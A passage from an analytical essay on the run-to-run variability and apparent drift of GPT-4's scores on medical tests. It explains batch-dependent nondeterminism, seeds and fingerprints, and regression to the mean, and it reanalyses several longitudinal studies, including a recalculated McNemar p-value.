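The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one run and the average. Judging by the counts in the draft, the predictive value and the sensitivity both typically moved by about one article. The predictive value looks much less stable because one article is a larger share of 15 than of 47.

### Judging one run against twenty

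The last 20 runs provide a yardstick for later ones. Suppose the hospital repeats the test and GPT-4 finds 41 of the 47 articles, or 87.2%. That is 5 points below the average, or 2.5 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve and nothing has changed, 95% of new runs should fall within

92.2 ± 2.09 × 2.0 × √(1 + 1/20) = 92.2 ± 4.3

or between 87.9% and 96.5%. (The 2.09 and the 1/20 allow for having only 20 runs to estimate from.) The new run is just outside this range, which is a good reason to run the test again. A run that found 42 articles would be unremarkable. For the predictive value the range is 63% to 85%, so a single run could drop by ten points without being good evidence of a change.

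The draft's result was also 41 out of 47, just below the range of the last 20 runs. This could mean GPT-4 improved, but the group changed its setup between the draft and those runs, and a single early run can't show how much the early scores varied.

The assumption of a bell curve is doubtful. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran GPT-4o and the open model Llama-3-70B 20 times each on college mathematics questions, and the scores were clearly not bell-shaped. Aronson's scores may be lopsided too. Three of the six articles that GPT-4 missed in the draft named the variant in a form that the software didn't search for. If GPT-4 missed those three every time, its sensitivity could never exceed 93.6%, but it could still fall a long way. A rougher check doesn't assume a bell curve. If nothing has changed, a new run has at most a 1 in 21 chance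 of scoring below all 20 earlier ones.

Scores can also depend on when the runs take place. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months in 2025. They found no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variation in average scores, which swung by 14 points from peak to trough. They suspected that providers take shortcuts when their servers are busy, but outsiders can't check this. One physics problem is also weak evidence about medical tasks. Still, 20 runs in a single afternoon might understate how much a model's performance varies.

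Repeated runs on the same articles, like those on Eriksen's 38 cases, show little about how the model would perform on other material. A different set of 47 articles with evidence could easily give a sensitivity about four points higher or lower.

### A new library, a fixed seed and few early runs

Aronson's scores became steadier at about the time the group upgraded a software library and started sending a fixed seed (42) with each request. The group may have made both changes together because OpenAI's instructions for using a seed told developers to upgrade its Python library first. Either change, or a change to the servers at Microsoft or OpenAI, could have made the scores steadier without any change in GPT-4.

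The seed is the least likely cause, because at temperature 0 the model should make no random choices for a seed to reproduce. OpenAI also initially supported the seed only for the first GPT-4 Turbo preview and one version of GPT-3.5, so it may have had no effect on an older GPT-4. The group could have narrowed down the causes by running the old and new setups on the same day, with and without the seed. If the old setup had still given erratic scores, the cause would have been on the hospital's side.

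The earlier dates also had few runs, which makes their averages unreliable. If two dates had three runs each, with the same standard deviation as the later runs (2.0 points), their average sensitivities would typically differ by 1.6 points through chance alone. If the early runs varied twice as much, the typical difference would be 3.3 points, and the largest gap among several dates would be larger still. Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI "Drift" and "Nondeterminism" Inconsistencies Are Important Considerations in Healthcare Applications* reports both drift and nondeterminism. But with so few early runs, nondeterminism alone might explain the apparent drift, so the study is good evidence that GPT-4's scores varied from run to run but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 changed.

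Mass General Brigham warns that developers might run a test set once and use the result to decide whether a clinical tool is ready, which could be unsafe. The warning applies whether the results differed because of run-to-run variation or change over time.

The same ambiguity affects tests of newer models. *GardenBench* (2026) gave a group of models the same tasks every day in late July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached its highest score, almost 75%, on 26 July, and other models overtook it again the next day. On 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model since its release. The daily averages can't show whether the change contributed to the peak.

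### How identical requests get different answers

At each step, a language model calculates a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the temperature *T* determines how strongly those scores affect the choice. If one token's score is higher than another's by *g*, the model is e^(*g*/*T*) times as likely to choose it. When *g* is 1, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.1. At 0, the software always chooses the token with the highest score, so runs that calculated the same scores would produce the same text.

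But the scores can differ slightly, because computers round numbers as they add them, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

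The order of the additions depends on how many other people are using the service. Providers save money by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. Thinking Machines showed that language models give exactly the same result every time they process the same batch, so the once-common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order is mostly wrong. A researcher testing GPT-4 can't see or control the batch size.

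These tiny differences affect which token is chosen only when two tokens are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small open model's predictions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed in 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%), always where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. Processing each text alone a second time changed no predictions. At that rate, a 300-token reply would have about a 43% chance of containing at least one such change, if the changes were independent.

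One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model continues from the text it has already written. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on.

Thinking Machines tested how much this matters by asking the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the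 time to generate 1,000 replies from 26 seconds to 42.

Such differences can affect test scores as well as wording. Atil's group ran five models ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only 66.7% of 282 accounting questions.

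A provider can also change a model's answers by moving the same snapshot to different hardware. Yuan's group ran four open models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 combinations. For the two models that answer more directly, it was under 2 points. With more precise arithmetic, the differences on that competition disappeared. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in identifying the processor type from the replies of three open models at temperature 0.

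Mixture-of-experts models can have a further source of variation. They contain many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024) explains that in some designs each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens per batch. Tokens from one input can then fill places that another input's tokens would have used, a problem that *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes for images. If GPT-4 worked this way, another user's request could push part of an article about a gene to a different expert, which would change the calculation by much more than a rounding error.

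We don't know whether this happened in GPT-4, because OpenAI hasn't published its design. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) mentions it as one of several competing hypotheses. It isn't inevitable in a mixture-of-experts model. Qwen3-235B is one, and fixing the order of additions was enough to make its replies identical. If there is no limit on how many tokens each expert accepts, other users' requests still affect how many reach it, and *RaMP* (2026) notes that this changes with every batch. But that only adds another source of rounding differences.

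### What a seed and a fingerprint guarantee

OpenAI introduced the system fingerprint together with the seed. Each reply includes this short code, which identifies the combination of model parameters, infrastructure and settings used to generate the reply. According to OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), outputs will "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all match.

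Its own demonstration, however, produced four different texts in five attempts at a short news item about Mars, even though GPT-3.5 ran at temperature 0 with the same seed and fingerprint each time. Microsoft's *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, which covers the service Aronson's group used, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. Aronson's group received identical fingerprints and still saw its scores vary.

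A matching fingerprint is therefore the provider's assurance that it hasn't changed the model or its configuration, but outsiders can't verify this. Requests with the same fingerprint can also be processed in batches of different sizes. A new fingerprint may reflect new infrastructure or a changed request setting instead of a new model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers can't use an old fingerprint to restore the earlier configuration. A log of fingerprints can still show that something changed between two test dates.

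Researchers now have less of this information. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reported that OpenAI had marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of a newer one. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes sending a hosted model exact copies of earlier requests with the same seeds. None of the four replies matched the original or included a fingerprint. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 matched.

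A researcher could report a temperature of 0 in good faith even though the model never used it. OpenAI's reasoning models don't accept a temperature setting, and a direct request that includes one fails. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that the same request succeeds through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, because OpenRouter silently handles the unsupported setting.

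### GPT-4 on 321 telephone interviews

A Chinese study found changes in GPT-4 that run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, used transcripts of calls to patients in a heart trial. GPT-4 had to work out whether the patient was the one speaking, and whether the patient had died, been in hospital, had surgery or taken medication. For each question it could answer "yes", "no", "uncertain" or "not mentioned". The group tested it on 321 calls from one hospital at three times:

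| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answers | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Sensitivity (correct "yes" answers found) | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Specificity (correct "no" answers found) | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

All three measures differed significantly across the dates (p below 0.001), and not all the differences were trivial. In January 2024 GPT-4 missed about one in five of the answers that should have been "no", compared with one in forty in April 2025. Five questions about each call, minus three for patients who had died, gave about 1,570 answers, and a sample that large can make even trivial differences significant.

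The four-point fall in agreement between September and January is also hard to attribute to chance if the answers are treated as independent. GPT-4 got about 196 answers wrong in September and 261 in January. Even if it got no question wrong in both months, McNemar's test would give a z of 3.0. However, answers about the same call are related, so the 1,570 answers carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If they were worth only 321 independent answers, z could be as low as 1.4.

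In the Amboss study of repeated medical questions, about one answer in ten changed between right and wrong from one round to the next. At that rate, two runs on 1,570 answers would typically differ by about 13 correct answers, or 0.8 points, whereas GPT-4 lost about 65 correct answers in the study by Shi's group. Shi's group reports no repeat runs on any of the three dates, so the rate of variation in its study is unknown, but that rate would have to be far higher than in the Amboss study to explain the fall.

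Overall agreement had returned almost to its original level by April 2025, but the kind of mistake had changed. GPT-4 missed 8.3% of the correct "yes" answers, up from 3.9% in September 2023, but wrongly answered "yes" far less often. It may simply have become more reluctant to answer "yes". In a clinical trial, missing a hospital stay is worse than falsely reporting one, because staff can check a false report, while a missed stay may never be discovered.

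A change in grading can't explain these results, because the reference answers were the same on all three dates. The model version is a bigger problem, because Shi and colleagues identify the GPT-4 versions only by month, although they give full dates for GPT-4o and the other models they tested. If they called the alias "gpt-4" through OpenAI's API, all three tests probably used the June 2023 snapshot, so the differences probably came from something other than a version change. If they used the ChatGPT website, GPT-4 Turbo had probably replaced the original model by January 2024. A change in the prompt could account for part of the fall but probably not all of it, because the three prompts the group tried on GPT-4 gave agreement between 86.0% and 87.6% on the full set of 1,046 calls.

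The group mainly wanted to test its own model, Fu-LLM, a small open model it had trained further on such interviews. Fu-LLM agreed with 94.7% of the reference answers for the same 321 calls. The researchers describe it as more robust over time than GPT-4, but they give only one score for it, which can't show how much it varies. They do have their own copy, so they can keep testing the same version indefinitely.

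## ChatGPT retests over six to eighteen months

Researchers couldn't choose a dated version of GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website, where students and doctors would ordinarily have used it, but several groups have retested it there after gaps of six months or more. Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) left the longest gap in *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, a study of the exam that new doctors in the UK have to pass. They took two practice papers from the Medical Schools Council's website and left out nine questions with images, which GPT-4 couldn't process when they began. They asked GPT-4 the other 191 questions on 10–15 June 2023 and again on 16–19 December 2024. In each round they asked every question in two separate chats, once on its own and once with its five answer options.

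| | June 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with answer options | 168 (88.0%) | 179 (93.7%) |
| Correct without options | 130 (68.1%) | 156 (81.7%) |
| Partly right without options | 19 | 12 |
| Wrong without options | 42 | 23 |

The group concluded that GPT-4 had "improved significantly over 18 months". GPT-4's scores did improve by more than chance would explain, but the group reported the stronger half of the evidence as if it were worthless.

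### A p-value of 1.00 for 26 more correct answers

Baskaran and colleagues used McNemar's test and counted partly right answers as wrong. They report p = 0.027 for the rise with answer options. For the much larger rise without options, from 130 to 156, they report p = 1.00, which would mean the answers showed no sign of improvement.

That second value is impossible. In McNemar's test, p is 1.00 only when the gains and losses are equal or differ by one, and here they differ by 26. The scores alone also put a limit on how weak the evidence can be. A question that changed between right and wrong must have been wrong in one of the two rounds. GPT-4 got 61 questions wrong in 2023 and 35 in 2024, so at most 96 can have changed, and

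z = 26 / √96 = 2.65

or more, if fewer questions changed. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

The paper's own results by subject allow a more exact answer. For each subject, only one combination of gains and losses fits both the scores and the reported p-value:

| Without answer options | Questions | Correct, 2023 | Correct, 2024 | Reported p | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
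|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 57 | 48 | 52 | 0.125 | 4 | 0 |
| Investigation | 27 | 17 | 19 | 0.687 | 4 | 2 |
| Core knowledge | 32 | 23 | 27 | 0.344 | 7 | 3 |
| Management | 43 | 22 | 32 | 0.052 | 16 | 6 |
| Pharmacology | 32 | 20 | 26 | 0.146 | 9 | 3 |
| All | 191 | 130 | 156 | 1.00 | 40 | 14 |

The p-value for the total is wrong. With 40 gains and 14 losses, it should be about 0.0005. The p-values for the five subjects seem right.

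The multiple-choice result holds up. With a net gain of 11 correct answers, a p-value of 0.027 fits only if 16 answers went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. Those 21 changes are 11% of the exam. About the same share changed between rounds of the Amboss study, where GPT-4 had probably stayed the same, so the number of changes is unremarkable. The evidence for an improvement is that about three-quarters of the changes were gains, which is fairly weak evidence. A Bonferroni correction for the two main comparisons would lower the significance threshold to 0.025, which the multiple-choice gain would just miss and the free-text gain would easily meet.

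The mistake affected how the group interpreted its results. Baskaran and colleagues argued that GPT-4 had become better at recognising a correct option but not at working out an answer, and that it needed further development to make its knowledge "application-based rather than recognition-based". Their data suggest the opposite, since GPT-4 gained 26 correct answers without options and 11 with them. They also wrote that results by subject "remained generally unchanged", though GPT-4's free-text score rose in all five. None of those rises was significant on its own, but the largest subject had only 57 questions.

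The free-text gain was larger on questions that need more than one step, such as making a diagnosis and then choosing a second-line drug because the patient can't take the first. GPT-4's correct answers rose from 35 to 49 out of 61 on these questions, and from 95 to 107 out of 130 on single-step questions. By December 2024 it did almost equally well on both kinds.

More generous marking in 2024 could explain some of the rise, but probably not all of it. One doctor marked the answers and referred doubtful ones to a senior colleague, and the paper doesn't mention mixing the two rounds together or hiding the dates. Even if all 19 partly right answers from 2023 had deserved full marks and none of the 12 from 2024 had, GPT-4 would still have gained seven correct answers. To remove the whole gain, the marker would also have had to misjudge answers that were plainly right or wrong. Marking is even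 less likely to explain the multiple-choice gain, because neither round had any partly right answers when GPT-4 was given options.

### One menu entry, more than one model

The group selected "GPT-4" in the website's menu in both rounds. The paper's settings table lists the exact model as "GPT-4 (both rounds)", but the group acknowledges elsewhere that OpenAI had probably changed the model behind that name.

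OpenAI's release notes list no change of model behind that menu item, but they aren't enough to establish which model answered on either date. The June 2023 round began three days before OpenAI released a new snapshot to developers and ended two days after, and the notes don't show whether or when the website switched to it.

The evidence of a change in November 2023 is better. In late September, OpenAI was still presenting web browsing as the way to get past ChatGPT's September 2021 knowledge cutoff. On 6 November, OpenAI announced in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) that ChatGPT Plus, the paid plan, now had information up to April 2023, the same cutoff as GPT-4 Turbo, which it released to developers that day. Adding nineteen months of knowledge requires further training, so subscribers were almost certainly getting a different model.

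Techzine reported that the newer GPT-4 Turbo, which subscribers got in April 2024, had information up to December 2023. GPT-4o had its own menu entry from May, so "GPT-4" in December 2024 most likely meant this version of GPT-4 Turbo or a later one that OpenAI didn't announce.

If so, the model that beat its predecessor on the UK exam was the one that Li's group had found worse at radiology quiz cases. Both results can be right, because a new version may improve at general medicine and get worse at listing rare diagnoses from a description of a scan. They also don't conflict with the small drop that Chen and colleagues found on US licensing questions, because that drop was between two much earlier snapshots.

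The menu caused another problem in June 2023, when new chats still opened with GPT-3.5 by default. The group opened a new chat for each of the 382 first-round prompts and had to switch to GPT-4 each time, so it could have forgotten on some of them. If just two forgotten switches led to wrong multiple-choice answers that GPT-4 would have got right, that result would lose its significance once they were corrected (14 gains against 5 losses gives p = 0.064). The free-text result could remain significant even with many more such errors.

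### Public questions and web browsing

The practice papers were on a public website with worked answers, and the group left web browsing on, so GPT-4 could have looked up answers instead of working them out. Baskaran and colleagues list this as a limitation that may have inflated accuracy.

Inflated scores in both rounds would explain a rise only if GPT-4 found more answers online in December 2024 than in June 2023. Changes to the ChatGPT website make this quite likely. In June 2023, browsing was in beta and had its own entry under GPT-4 in the menu, so anyone who picked plain "GPT-4" got a model that couldn't search. According to OpenAI, subscribers could use browsing without switching modes from November 2023.

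The paper lists browsing as "on" and the configuration as identical in both rounds, but it can't have been quite identical because some of the settings didn't exist in June 2023. The group reports turning off ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, and leaving blank the custom instructions, which UK users didn't have until August 2023. The description seems to fit the website of December 2024, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 could search in June 2023.

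Contamination through training would also favour the second round. The questions and answers were online by 10 June 2023, when the group first downloaded the papers. The original GPT-4 was trained on text that mostly ended in September 2021, while the version Techzine described was trained on text up to December 2023.

The group reasoned that a model with access to the answers should have scored 100%, and suggested hallucination (making things up) and human-like bias as reasons why it hadn't. A simpler explanation is that a model with browsing doesn't search for every question, and a model may not remember a page it was trained on. If GPT-4 had looked up or remembered 11 answers that it would otherwise have got wrong, that would account for the whole multiple-choice gain.

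The gap between the two question formats is some evidence against widespread copying. A model that had found the answer key would answer correctly with or without the options, but in December 2024 GPT-4 still got 23 fewer questions right without them. It probably wasn't copying the answers to at least those questions. Researchers could check further by looking for web links in the saved replies, since ChatGPT links to its sources when it browses. They could also have turned browsing off and added questions written after December 2023, which couldn't have been in the model's training data.

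I put most weight on the free-text result. It is too large to be chance, and marking alone is unlikely to explain it. The most likely explanation is that the website was serving a newer model by December 2024. We don't know how much of the gain came from better medical reasoning and how much from the model having seen or found the answers.

### A peak and a decline in bowel-disease answers

A few changed answers can easily look like a trend, as a shorter study shows. In *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, Ozturk, Ergul and colleagues (2025) wrote 102 questions, half multiple-choice and half true-or-false, based on European guidelines for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. They asked ChatGPT all of them on days 0, 15 and 180, with a new chat for each question.

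| Correct answers | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, out of 51 | 46 | 47 | 43 |
| True-or-false, out of 51 | 47 | 47 | 50 |
| Both, out of 102 | 93 | 94 | 93 |

The group concluded that multiple-choice performance peaked at 15 days and then fell below its starting level. The peak was one question above the first score. After the peak, seven answers changed from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 34% of the time, so this is hardly evidence of a decline. The group's own comparison of the three scores gave p = 0.471.

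The true-or-false answers improved over the same period, with four going from wrong to right and none the other way. Across both formats, there were seven gains and seven losses after day 15. (By those counts, the true-or-false score on day 15 should be 46 instead of 47, which would make the total 93 on all three dates.) A study that used only one format would therefore report a decline with multiple-choice questions or an improvement with true-or-false ones.

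The study's significant results concern ratings. Five of the researchers rated each answer for accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 6, and for completeness, from 1 to 3. They rated the multiple-choice answers higher on day 15 than on the other two dates (p = 0.001). However, the median accuracy rating was 6 on all three dates, and the ratings on day 180 didn't differ significantly from those on day 0. The test also appears to treat the five researchers' ratings as independent, although five ratings of one answer are much weaker evidence than ratings of five different answers. The replies on day 15 may have been better, but the ratings don't show a decline below the starting level.

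Ozturk and colleagues also cite a kappa of 0.18 as a sign that the multiple-choice answers were unstable, but kappa is a poor guide when nearly every answer is right. Between day 15 and day 180, 41 of the 51 answers (80%) stayed right or stayed wrong. Two unrelated sets of answers with 47 and 43 correct would match on 79% of questions by chance, so a kappa calculated from right and wrong answers would be only 0.07. The same ten changes would produce a much higher kappa on a harder test.

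The study can't identify a version change either, because it names the model only as ChatGPT-4. It ran from April to November 2024. OpenAI gave subscribers a new GPT-4 Turbo that April and GPT-4o in May, so the three rounds may have tested different models. The group chose its dates partly to see whether ChatGPT would learn over time, but a model doesn't answer a question better just because two weeks have passed since someone asked it.

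### Why failed questions improve on a retest

The bowel-disease researchers described re-asking the questions ChatGPT had got wrong as one of the most important parts of their study. They also re-asked the other questions, so they could see losses as well as gains. A study that retests only the failures will show only gains, even if the model has not changed.

Suppose an unchanged model takes a 1,000-question exam. It always gets the same 700 questions right and the same 100 wrong, and it gets each of the other 200 right half the time.

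| Questions | Right first time | Wrong first time | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 it always gets right | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 it gets right half the time | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 it always gets wrong | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

If a researcher retests only the 200 failed questions, the model will now get 50 of them right, and adding those to the original 800 would make its accuracy appear to rise from 80% to 85%. A full retest would still give 800 correct answers, because the model would also miss 50 questions that it got right by luck the first time.

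Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items chosen for a poor result, such as a wrong answer, tend to do better when retested, because some of them were in the group partly by chance, and chance usually won't produce the same result again. This can happen without any change in the model if its answers vary randomly.

### The 919 wrong answers

Roy, Khatua and colleagues retested failures in this way in *Beyond Accuracy* (2024). To classify GPT-4's mistakes on US licensing questions, they asked it to explain its choice and why the other options were wrong. They sent it 10,178 questions through the API at the end of August 2023 and received 5,072 responses, of which 4,153 were right and 919 wrong. On 28 January 2024 they asked the 919 questions it had got wrong again, and GPT-4 got 214 (23.3%) right.

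The researchers called this "positive drift behavior" and wrote that "after model updates, GPT-4 corrects itself". They didn't repeat any of the 4,153 questions GPT-4 had got right. If it had since started getting 214 of those wrong, or about one in twenty, its accuracy would not have changed.

The Amboss study ran its three rounds within four weeks, so it gives an idea of how much an unchanged model's answers vary. By its figures, about 34% of the questions GPT-4 got wrong in one round were answered correctly in another, and about 5.7% of those it got right were answered incorrectly. At those rates, Roy and colleagues would have seen more than the 214 corrections they found, and about 237 of GPT-4's 4,153 right answers would have become wrong. The comparison is rough because the questions and prompts were different, but chance could easily produce 214 corrections.

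The model may not have changed between the two runs. The group doesn't name a snapshot, but if it called the alias "gpt-4", both runs most likely used the June 2023 snapshot. The group also set the temperature to 0.8, which allows much more random variation in the answers than the 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used. If the model was the same in both runs, the experiment accidentally measured how many of its mistakes one version of GPT-4 would correct if asked again.

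The mistakes that GPT-4 corrected fit this explanation. Medical annotators had examined 300 of the 919 wrong answers and labeled some as reasonable even though they didn't match the answer key. Under the group's stricter standard, which required two annotators to agree, about 29% of answers had this label. Among the corrected answers that met the same standard, 27 of 47, or 57%, had it. If two options are both defensible, the model is likely to give them similar probabilities, so a second attempt may well produce the other one.

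The group also concluded from the retest that most of GPT-4's mistakes were not just due to chance. That conclusion is sound, because GPT-4 got 705 of the 919 questions wrong again.

### Residency questions in Brazil

A Brazilian study shows how much a retest of only the failed questions leaves out. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* (Souto, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) used 1,041 questions from the exams that doctors in Brazil take to enter specialist training. GPT-4 answered all of them in September 2023 and got 846 right (81.3%). GPT-4o answered the same questions between July and September 2024 and got 894 right (85.9%).

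GPT-4 missed 195 questions and GPT-4o missed 147, including 92 that both missed. So GPT-4o correctly answered 103 questions that GPT-4 had missed, but missed 55 that GPT-4 had got right.

| | If GPT-4o had answered only GPT-4's failures | GPT-4o on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's mistakes corrected | 103 of 195 | 103 of 195 |
| GPT-4's right answers lost | unknown | 55 of 846 |
| Apparent accuracy | 91.2% | 85.9% |
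| Apparent gain over GPT-4 | 9.9 points | 4.6 points |

Retesting only the questions ChatGPT first got wrong would have more than doubled the apparent improvement. The net improvement is still convincing. With 103 gains and 55 losses, McNemar's test gives a z of 3.82, which chance would produce about once in 7,000 attempts. The group used a test meant for separate sets of questions, which gives a z of only 2.84. But as with the UK exam, the questions and answers were public, so a newer model may have been trained on them.

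The group then gave the 92 questions that both models had missed, and no others, to three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2024 o1-preview got 49 right (53%). In April 2025 o3 got 44 (48%) and o4-mini-high got 33 (36%).

These scores can't be compared with those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored zero on the 92 questions only because the group chose questions both had missed. If either model had answered them again, it would probably have got some right. Of the questions GPT-4 missed in two rounds of the Amboss study, it got about 20% right in the remaining round. At that rate it would get about 18 of the 92, so o1-preview's 49 very likely reflects a real advantage on these questions. But nobody knows how many of the other 949 questions o1-preview would have missed.

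The scores also don't show that OpenAI's reasoning models got worse between September 2024 and April 2025. The difference between o1-preview and o3 is five questions, which can't be significant in an exact McNemar test, even if every change went the same way (p = 0.063). The o4-mini-high model is smaller, so its lower score isn't evidence of a decline over time.

Choosing only failed questions may have affected another of the group's findings. On the full exam, GPT-4 and GPT-4o did slightly, but not significantly, better on questions mainly requiring recall than on those requiring analysis. On the 92 failures, the reasoning models did better on the analysis questions. o1-preview scored 63% on analysis and 40% on recall. Souto and colleagues suggested that step-by-step reasoning had helped with the harder problems, which is plausible. But a recall question that two strong models both miss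 may well depend on an obscure local fact or have a doubtful answer key, and reasoning won't help much with either. The group could have tested this by giving o1-preview all 1,041 questions, or a random sample of those the earlier models had got right.

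## Competing training goals and other proposed causes

GPT-4 scored lower on the radiology quiz cases in June 2023, and Li's group wrote that the variability "could stem from optimization on competing metrics, such as safety or inference speed", according to AuntMinnie. Kathy McKeown of Columbia University had already suggested a similar explanation for the prime number results to Scientific American, saying that OpenAI may have prioritized safety and accidentally affected other abilities.

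The explanation needs three things to be true:

- OpenAI optimised GPT-4 for some other goal between the two versions.
- Pursuing that goal made the model worse at diagnosis.
- The loss was large enough to account for the lower score.

There is good evidence that OpenAI had training goals besides medical accuracy, and some evidence that pursuing such goals can reduce that accuracy. There is almost no evidence about how much accuracy GPT-4 lost in this way between March and June.

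### How a company could choose the worse diagnostician

Suppose a company gives each new version three tests and releases it if the weighted score goes up. These numbers are invented:

| | Weight | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles dangerous requests properly | 50% | 80 | 90 |
| Uses outside software correctly | 40% | 70 | 75 |
| Names the right diagnosis | 10% | 60 | 54 |
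| Weighted score | | 74.0 | 80.4 |

The new version scores much higher overall, although it is six points worse at diagnosis. The company would prefer the current version only if diagnosis made up more than 56% of the total weight, with the other two weights kept in the same proportion to each other. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has little reason to give diagnosis that much weight, and may not test it at all.

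The scores don't show why diagnosis got worse. Training the model to be careful may have made it reluctant to name alarming diseases, which would be a trade-off between safety and diagnostic accuracy. Or the loss may have been an accident that the company overlooked because it was tracking other measures. The difference matters to doctors because a later version could recover from an accidental loss without becoming less safe. The sentence from Li's group covers both possibilities.

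In July 2023 OpenAI wrote that it looks at "a large number of evaluation metrics" when deciding whether to release a model. Outsiders don't know how it weighed them or whether any were medical.

### What OpenAI was aiming for in June 2023

In the same statement, OpenAI listed "instruction following, factual accuracy, and refusal behavior" among its targets for new versions. It had also trained the June snapshot in function calling, recognising when a request needs outside software, such as a weather service, and replying in the format that software expects. Chen and colleagues' tests fit this account, since the June snapshot answered far fewer sensitive questions than the March one. OpenAI was clearly optimising GPT-4 for things other than diagnosis, including safety.

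But factual accuracy was also a target, and improving it should have helped with medicine. Speed was not a listed target. When OpenAI announced the June snapshots, it cut the price of GPT-3.5's input by 25% but announced no cut for GPT-4. Between the snapshots, the number of quiz cases answered correctly rose by eight for GPT-3.5 and fell by 17 for GPT-4. Neither change is certain to be real, but if cost-cutting had lowered accuracy, one would expect the drop in GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4.

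### GPT-4 before and after safety training

Two publications from March 2023 compared GPT-4's base model, which had only been pre-trained, with GPT-4 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this form of fine-tuning, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kinds they rate highly.

Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, gave both models multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They tested each model with no examples in the prompt and then with five solved questions. Four of the larger sets show the pattern:

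| Percentage correct | Questions | Base, no examples | Released, no examples | Base, five examples | Released, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing self-assessment | 2,173 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 88.4 | 86.7 |
| US licensing sample exam | 376 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| MedQA, US questions with four options | 1,273 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 81.4 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | 4,183 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 |

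(The base model's totals for the two licensing tests come from its scores on the three parts of each, weighted by the number of questions.)

Without examples in the prompt, the base model did better on all 14 question sets that the group tested, by an average of 3.5 percentage points. With five examples, its average lead was 2.8 points, and the released model did better on one set. On the self-assessment without examples, the base model got about 77 more questions right. That difference is too large for chance to explain, because z would be at least 3.07 even if the two models had never missed the same question.

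OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) seems to contradict this. Across the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that RLHF "does not substantially alter base model capability".

However, the average is a poor measure of how RLHF affected medical performance. The exams ranged from law school admission to wine theory, and RLHF lowered the score on 15 of them and raised it on 13. Each exam counted equally, regardless of length. On a 25-question mathematics contest, the RLHF model got three more questions right than the base model, which raised its average by 0.4 points, more than the whole difference between the two models' averages.

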